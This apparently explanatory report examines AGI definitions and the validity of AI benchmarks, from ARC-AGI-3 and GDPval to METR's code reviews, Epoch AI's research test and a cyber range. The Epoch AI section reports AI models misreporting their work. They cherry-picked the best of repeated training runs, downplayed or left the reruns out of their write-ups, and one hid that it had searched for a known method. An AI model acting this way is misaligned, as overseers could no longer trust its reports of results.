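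The first reason for caution is that the games have deterministic rules, fixed goals and only a handful of controls. ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A system can learn such a game by testing one hypothesis at a time, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which isn't true of most jobs.

Astra's other results did not rise as much. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, so a higher score was possible. Astra made far fewer false statements on one test and improved at long pieces of office work, but it got worse at a set of tasks weighted by economic value. By the standard that Cronbach and Meehl applied to coaching, a rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent should have brought broader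 gains if the test measured a general ability to learn. But an index of existing skills may be slow to reflect better learning, so this is only moderate evidence that the test does not measure that ability.

I think Astra can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar, predictable worlds, and that models could not do this at the start of 2026. We don't know how far this ability extends beyond such worlds.

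OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent score to announce an era of AGI, but ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." This was consistent with the foundation's statement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No collection of 135 games could establish that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* is harder to defend, because it describes the tests as the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence.

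ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the tasks will require genuinely new ideas. The foundation based its first three tests on things that ordinary people do easily and machines can't, but most people don't find it easy to invent something new.

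## Definitions of AGI used by companies, researchers and forecasters

Whether OpenAI was right to announce an era of AGI depends on the definition, and the term has had several from the start. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that could work almost anywhere a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the term in 2001 as a book title. People who use the term today may define it by criteria as different as a company's profits and a machine's reaction time.

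### Definitions by economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An economic standard has advantages because it covers far more than chess or conversation, and employers have a reason to notice when the work they pay for is bad.

However, the charter uses the plural "systems". A company could train one program to do accounts, another to read X-rays, and so on across the economy, at great expense each time. Together, these programs might satisfy the charter even if none could learn a job its developers had not prepared it for. Chollet's objection to skill that developers produce with training data would apply to the whole collection.

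Which work counts as economically valuable also changes over time. Most American workers farmed in 1800. Machines now do most of that work, which is partly why farming is a small share of the economy. If AI took over half of today's work, the price of that work would fall and people would spend more on whatever machines still did badly. AI could then take over one occupation after another for decades and still not do "most economically valuable work", unless someone fixed the list of jobs in advance.

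OpenAI has also used more than one wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. A machine that made brilliant discoveries but needed constant supervision might meet this description but not the charter's.

Other economic tests are easier to pass by luck. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. An AI that staked the whole sum on a fair bet at nine to one would have a 10% chance of passing, so a developer who entered fifty such AIs could expect about five to pass.

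### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years a definition of AGI had legal force. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and gained rights to sell its technology, but those rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the wording of OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. A 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information later described, therefore specified that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

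The profit threshold is absurd as a description of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. A very capable system might also earn little if several companies had equally good ones and competed on price. But the threshold makes sense as a commercial compromise. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it, and under the threshold Microsoft would lose its rights only when the technology could earn enough to pay the investors in full.

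In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first.

The panel's verdict soon stopped mattering. The terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April give it a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. When OpenAI announced an era of AGI about four months later, neither the licence nor the payments depended on whether that claim was true.

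### Two measures of paid work

Researchers have tried to measure economic ability more directly by giving AI systems paid work to do. Two such tests from autumn 2025 gave very different results.

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 per cent that December.

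The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients. The projects include animations, architectural plans, video games and product designs, and took people 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

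Length could account for much of the gap. If a 29-hour project consisted of four seven-hour pieces, an AI did each piece well enough 47.6 per cent of the time, and the client rejected any project with a bad piece, the AI would complete only about 5 per cent of projects. This calculation is crude because good and bad pieces probably cluster together. The kind of work also differs. GDPval asks mainly for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce fairly easily, whereas many freelance projects require someone to look closely at a drawing or video and notice what is wrong with it.

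Both tests also leave out much of what people do at work, so a system could do very well on GDPval and still be a poor employee. The AI receives a finished brief and the files it needs. It doesn't have to find out what a client wants, decide which problem is worth solving or deal with colleagues over several months.

The 2025 scores are too old to describe current models, and a later result is hard to compare with them. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.5 an Elo rating of 1785 on its own version of GDPval, the highest at the time. Elo ratings reflect how often models beat each other, so they don't measure how a model compares with a professional.

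### Scoring ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by its mental abilities rather than its economic value. These abilities must be at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological classification of human abilities based on a century of factor analysis. They chose ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 per cent of the total score, and divided most of them into narrower abilities with their own points.

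| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A tester works through the narrow abilities one by one, for example by asking the system to recall the gist of a story some time after hearing it, or to say whether two rhythms are the same. The tester may use existing benchmarks, but Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on one as necessary but not sufficient, because a fixed set of questions rarely covers a whole ability. Companies also sometimes train on material very close to a test, and rephrasing the questions can help to catch this.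 Because so much is left to the tester, two testers could give the same system different scores.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Its parameters no longer changed after training, so it could not keep learning from its work as a new employee does. It could compensate by rereading a long record of past events. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Another contortion is searching the internet for a fact that the model can't reliably recall.

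In this report's terms, a contortion such as keeping notes is a correlate of memory, but that label shouldn't settle whether notes can substitute for memory. People keep diaries, and a machine whose notes let it work as well after six months as someone with a good memory would have what an employer needs. Researchers can test whether notes are enough by giving the machine a six-month job.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expected continual learning to require a breakthrough, though one no bigger than the first reasoning models, and ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent on it by the end of 2028. In August 2026 the definition's website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it left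 out a year of rapid progress.

The total is less informative than the ten separate scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but is severely impaired because it can't store memories. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Taken literally, that would mean scoring a system by its lowest ability, which would give GPT-5 a score of 0 instead of 57.

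Some of the ten abilities may also not belong in a core. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, earned a degree from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books. She would have scored at most 80 per cent, because she would have lost all the points for visual and auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors, yet a tenth of their score depends on hearing, music and speech.

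Like any theory built on factor analysis, the one used to choose these abilities could miss some that nearly everyone has, such as the ability to pursue a goal for years. A machine might lack one of these and still score 100 per cent. There is also some evidence that machine abilities don't group as human ones do, since Ilić and Gignac did not find the human groupings they expected in language models' scores.

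### DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale. They rate a system on how well it performs and how general it is. A general system at the "Competent" level performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The level below "Competent" is "Emerging", and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the AI systems of about 2024 had not passed that level.

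The scale can classify the AlphaGo program as a virtuoso at Go and nothing else. But the definition requires a given level of performance only on "most tasks". If an examiner chose 100 tasks, and a system reached the 99th percentile on 60 of them and failed the other 40 completely, the definition, read literally, would make it a Virtuoso AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and they proposed five degrees of it.

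The company's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, deals with some of this. It lists ten faculties that a general intelligence should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. The framework thus treats learning as a separate faculty but leaves out speed, because speed depends partly on hardware.

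To evaluate a system, testers would first give it many private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, with an outside body checking the results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Finally, they would plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty. This profile does not have to be combined into one score, so a system that reasoned very well but had no memory would be easy to spot.

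Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a much stricter standard than being a typical person. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that meets it would match at least half of the people in the sample. But if people's scores on the faculties follow normal distributions and each pair correlates at 0.5, about as highly as ordinary mental tests do, only one person in eleven would meet it. A machine could fail this standard and still have a better all-round profile than most of the people it was compared with.

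The framework is still largely a plan. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also face the harness problem. They would test the whole system, tools included, because companies sell whole systems and often don't disclose the parts. But a system that looks up historical dates on the internet has not shown that it remembers them. As a partial remedy, they would let the people in the comparison use the same tools.

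### All tasks and all occupations

A small change in the wording of a definition can move forecasts by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites the results, which were an even chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

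This gap is odd because an occupation is made up of tasks. A machine that can do every task a nurse does can presumably do the nurse's job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or only slightly later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap can't come from asking more sceptical people about occupations. It also told both groups to consider what machines could do and ignore whether society would adopt them.

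The survey's researchers did not know the reason. People may have pictured "tasks" as short, well-defined exercises and "occupations" as everything a job involves, including responsibility and trust. The group asked about occupations had also just thought about particular jobs, which may have reminded them of difficulties. If either explanation is right, many respondents did not have a single, clear capability in mind when they made their forecasts.

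The 2023 answers are also well out of date as forecasts. Respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. The medians for the two questions fell by 13 and 48 years in about a year, from 2060 and 2164 in the previous survey. The gap between the answers to the two questions is the more durable finding, and it is a good reason to ask anyone who gives a date for AGI which question they are answering.

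### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of the AGI era and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society observed that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

The society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed, and the evidence is patchy. Several tests need a robot. In the one suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of human jobs that a machine can do acceptably. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's preferred harness, doesn't measure that. Its scores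 of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam suggest that it still couldn't do a good deal of work.

The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, appeared within days of these statements, but it came from a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Astra formalised and checked the proof.

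Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, replied to Huang within hours. Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But in a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that Astra itself looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a real advance.

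Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on in 2024 for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three much harder tasks are producing a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Marcus and Brundage would count completing eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

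Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objects that several of these tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult. The first objection has some merit, because a system that did everything except the three prizeworthy tasks would score seven and fail, as would nearly every human. Success on eight tasks would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, but failure wouldn't show much. The charge that Marcus moved the goalposts is weaker, because he and Brundage published their list almost two years before Astra and about ten months before the definition based on a well-educated adult.

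The three researchers Musser interviewed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* had thought about AGI for decades, and they disagreed just as much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so an early language model could be general without being very good, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He suggests that predicting text is special because doing it well requires knowledge of the world and lets people ask the system for almost anything.

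His distinction is sound, and it fits the evidence that training on text improved many skills together. But being able to ask a model for anything has little value if the answers are bad. Because early language models satisfied this definition, employers and governments can't use it to see what changed between those models and Astra, which is what most people asking about AGI want to know.

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. This standard resembles Chollet's definition, and a machine could do all human work and still not meet it. It is most useful for predicting how a system will perform where there is little to read.

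Ben Goertzel, whose book had popularised the term AGI, found that Astra did nothing he couldn't have done himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first is a surprising reason to withhold the label, because a machine that could do everything an experienced AI researcher can do would satisfy most definitions of human-level intelligence. But Goertzel was describing only the work he had given Astra, and his point about creativity concerns where the ideas came from. If he supplied them all, Astra's output partly reflected his own ability.

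The three could agree on every result Astra had produced and still disagree about whether it was AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

### Value judgements in the definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such disagreements are partly about values. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does, so anyone who defines it has to decide which behaviour is worth having. OpenAI's charter counts work that people pay for, which includes caring for someone's parents if an agency charges for it, but not if they provide the same care themselves.

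They find similar choices in definitions that seem neutral. Morris and colleagues began *Levels of AGI* to find a common vocabulary, but they also said that the tasks should reflect more than economic value, and they left out physical work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that omission puzzling, since testing whether a machine can make coffee is no harder than testing whether it can write an essay. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI at first included physical jobs such as repairing a car, and that most researchers moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind. This change reversed the AI effect, because it lowered the standard towards what machines could do.

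The criticism is right about the choice of tasks, but some questions about AGI are still factual. Once nursing has been chosen as a task, for example, people with opposite values could agree on whether a machine can do it, and on whether the machine's skill at nursing comes from something that would also help it to teach.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests asking of any definition who wrote it, who profits from the result, who certifies that result and who may change the definition. On those questions, the Microsoft contract improved in October 2025, when outside experts gained a say. Brockman's and Huang's statements do badly, because OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. Their financial interest is a reason to want a definition that they did not choose after seeing the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

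### Thresholds for particular dangers

Governments and safety teams can often avoid the word "intelligence". Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some dangerous systems could arrive before or after AGI, and they name several separately, including an AI that can engineer a pandemic and one that can carry out cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure. Leading companies take a similar approach in their safety frameworks, where they name particular capabilities, describe the level at which each becomes dangerous and set out the precautions they will take when a model reaches it.

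OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. In the April 2025 edition, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, because they could do harm before anyone outside the company had used them.

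OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested them independently and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range, a simulated network for practising attacks, imitated a company with hardened defences, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run that finished, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

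These results closely match the second description of "Critical". The target was hardened, the models worked alone from start to finish, and they found methods that nobody had planted for them. The institute concluded that the evidence supports OpenAI's rating. There is room for doubt, because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is proper when testing capabilities but makes the models more dangerous than the public versions. Still, wrongly rating the models "High" could do far more harm than wrongly rating them "Critical", so it seems sensible not to wait for a perfect test.

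This verdict did not require deciding whether Astra was intelligent, because the network would have been just as compromised if Astra had broken in by recombining techniques from its training data. The difference between core and correlate does matter when generalising from one simulated company to thousands of real ones, because a model that only knew tricks for networks like this one would be a much smaller threat.

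Safety thresholds also change developers' incentives when they test their models. A company that advertises AGI wants its model to score well, but a company whose model crosses a danger threshold faces delay and expense, so it has a reason to test half-heartedly. Outside testers are useful in both cases, though they have to watch for inflated scores in the first and understated scores in the second.

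Nobody can set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of, but a limit on general ability might cover dangers missing from a named list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman now want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. To enforce such limits, the companies would need to agree on how to measure a step.

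## Experiments that separate a high score from the capability

If AI companies agreed to advance in measured steps, they would need tests whose scores rise only when the capability does. Few benchmarks come with evidence that their scores behave this way. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts used a shared list of questions, such as what each benchmark was supposed to measure and how its makers had chosen the tasks. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none, and slightly under half came with no evidence or argument for their construct validity. Only about one in six used statistical tests to compare models.

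A benchmark can be good without defining what it measures. A test of long division hardly needs a definition, and any definition of "reasoning" will be contested. But without a definition, people who rely on the scores have to find out what they mean in some other way, often after developers have spent a year or two optimising for them. Researchers have four main ways to find out.

| Experiment | What stays the same | What changes | What a gap suggests | What it leaves open |
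|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or fresh questions | The model and the skill | The particular questions | Familiarity raised the old score | Whether the new questions are harder or faulty |
| Probe of what a model learned | The trained model | The task it has to adapt to | It did the first task without the general rule | Whether different training would have produced the rule |
| Expert judgement | The model's answers | Who marks them | The automatic marker misses something | Whether the model could supply it if asked |
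| Held-out real work | The goal and the starting point | An AI does the work instead of a person | Benchmark skills don't add up to the job | Which skill is missing, and how a typical person would do |

### New questions for old tests

The simplest of these experiments tests models on new questions that resemble the old ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, and checked that people found them about as hard as the originals. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of the old questions tended to drop further, which suggests that those models had partly memorised the questions. The best models hardly dropped. Even a model that falls from 80 to 72 per cent can still do a lot of arithmetic.

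Altering a question can reveal more than replacing it. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 difficult mathematics problems in two ways. If a problem asks for the solutions of an equation that factorises neatly, a simple alteration changes the numbers but leaves the method intact, while a hard one changes the equation so that factorising no longer works. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the hard alterations than on the originals. Some models kept using the old method without checking that it still applied. But the altered problems were also inherently harder, so familiarity with the originals probably explains only part of the drop.

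Stronger models have closed some of these gaps quickly. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of their release, and experts marked the full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and the other models earned less than 5 per cent. Some of them had done very well in recent contests that require only a final number, so they struggled more with writing proofs than with new problems. Four months later, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The March test revealed a real weakness but was a poor guide to how long it would last.

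Memorisation is also a concern in programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems reported in open-source software. A model changes the code to try to fix each problem, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues showed models only the description of each problem and asked which file contained the fault. The best model named the right file 76 per cent of the time for projects in the benchmark, but no model did better than 53 per cent for projects outside it. The models apparently remembered something about the benchmark's projects, though perhaps only because those projects are famous.

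OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explained that some of the tests were flawed and that material from the benchmark had leaked into training data. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

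Anyone comparing scores on the two benchmarks between those dates could easily have blamed memorisation for the whole difference. If no correct patch can pass a broken task, a perfect programmer would score only about 70 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro.

### What a model of planetary orbits learned

New questions of the same type cannot show whether a model has found the rule behind its answers, since a good enough shortcut will also work on them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues designed an experiment to check for the rule in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the paths of planets in new systems almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict planetary motion well, decades before Isaac Newton explained it by gravity. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned Newton's law of gravity.

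Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the model a little further on a related task, which was to give the force on a planet instead of its next position. A model that already worked with something like Newton's law should need few examples.
2. They compared its answers with the true forces. The answers were poor.
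3. They ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. When the predictions came from a method that had access to the true masses and distances, the program recovered Newton's law. When they came from the transformer, it produced a different formula for each group of solar systems, one of which had a sine nested inside another sine.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves were good at choosing legal ones, but on new tasks they tended to treat different positions alike if the same next moves were legal. They had learned few distinctions beyond those their training rewarded.

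They also gave three commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, some of the forces and asked for the rest. The formulas that fitted the models' answers weren't Newton's law either, although all three could have stated the law if asked. Having knowledge and applying it unprompted are evidently different abilities. These models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do.

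One reply is that the model didn't have to learn about forces to predict orbits. A planet alone with its star follows an ellipse, and anyone who knows the ellipse can predict the planet's position without knowing why it moves that way. It would be harsh to call this a trick, because ellipses describe every such orbit, and a system that had learned them would have learned something general, though less general than Newton's law.

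In a second reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues changed how a transformer learned orbits. They had it predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to its inputs so that small errors didn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newtonian forces. The original failure was therefore not a limit of transformers in general.

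But Liu and colleagues knew in advance that a planet's next movement depends only on its present state, which is a large part of Newton's insight. By Chollet's measure, this knowledge counts as a prior they supplied, so the model deserves less credit for the discovery.

The probe can also miss knowledge that a model has, because a short period of extra training may fail to connect that knowledge to the new task. Success on a probe like this is therefore more informative than failure.

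### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

When a person fixes a software fault, they usually write readable code and explain the fix for whoever works on it next. An automatic grader checks only whether the program behaves correctly. Developers also use such graders to reward models during training, and this reward gives a model no reason to make its code readable or explain the fix.

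METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automatic grading with human review. The first comparison, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts and found that none was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project without further changes.

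Of those 15 attempts, 11 had also failed the tests, so comparing 38 per cent with zero is misleading. Only four had passed, and if half of all passing patches were good enough, there would still be about a one in sixteen chance of all four failing review. Of the four, one had not solved the problem, three lacked proper documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one usable, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

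The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much larger. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

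The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those human patches. Expert judgement is therefore a noisy measure too, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to correct for this. For example, if maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the fault at all, errors that the tests had missed. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

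METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The 24 points include problems of style, which an employer can fix by asking for a different style, as well as faults that the model cannot find, which asking won't fix.

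It is also unclear whether the gap between the automatic score and the adjusted acceptance rate is growing. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster, but when METR counted only models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, which could easily be due to chance. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

### Research with the answer held back

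Fixing a reported fault is still a well-defined job. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also start from a brief someone else has written. AI companies want their models to do research, which is hard to mark because nobody knows the answer in advance.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by using a known answer that was too recent to be in the models' main training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Epoch AI then measured each model's improvement as a share of the improvement from SDPO.

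On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after equal training time and counted only what the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that 15 per cent seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models claimed more than this. They repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, which is a clear case of regressional Goodhart. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. If Epoch AI had relied on the write-ups,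 its test would have measured how well the models present research.

By the time Epoch AI published the results, there were newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the letters "SDPO". Astra's task had become recalling and implementing a method instead of discovering one, so its score can't be compared with Sol's as a measure of discovery. This kind of test stops working once the answer enters the training data, so Epoch AI will need a new paper for each generation of models.

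Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from weak execution rather than a lack of ideas.

SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked. Many human researchers with 3,000 processor hours would also have found nothing, and most such failures go unpublished. The 15 per cent figure measures Sol against a successful team rather than a typical one, and it comes from a single problem.

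Studies with other designs support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The authors may have favoured answers like their own, although they were well placed to spot a weak one. Prime Intellect, an AI company, removed its agents' internet access, partly because earlier agents may have focused too much on existing work. None of the new runs produced a fundamentally new method, but the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. Such tests can therefore detect progress before any model fully succeeds.

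The problem also appears in newer models and outside machine-learning research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard it expects of its employees. The index is still useful for ranking models, but a top place on it doesn't mean a model can do the job of someone at a research institute.

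### From test problems to new theorems

In mathematics, new results have followed high test scores, although there were good reasons to distrust the scores. FrontierMath, the set of very difficult problems on which GPT-6 Astra did well, comes from Epoch AI, but OpenAI paid for it. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that the two organisations agreed to keep the funding secret until o3 was released, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train o3 on the problems.

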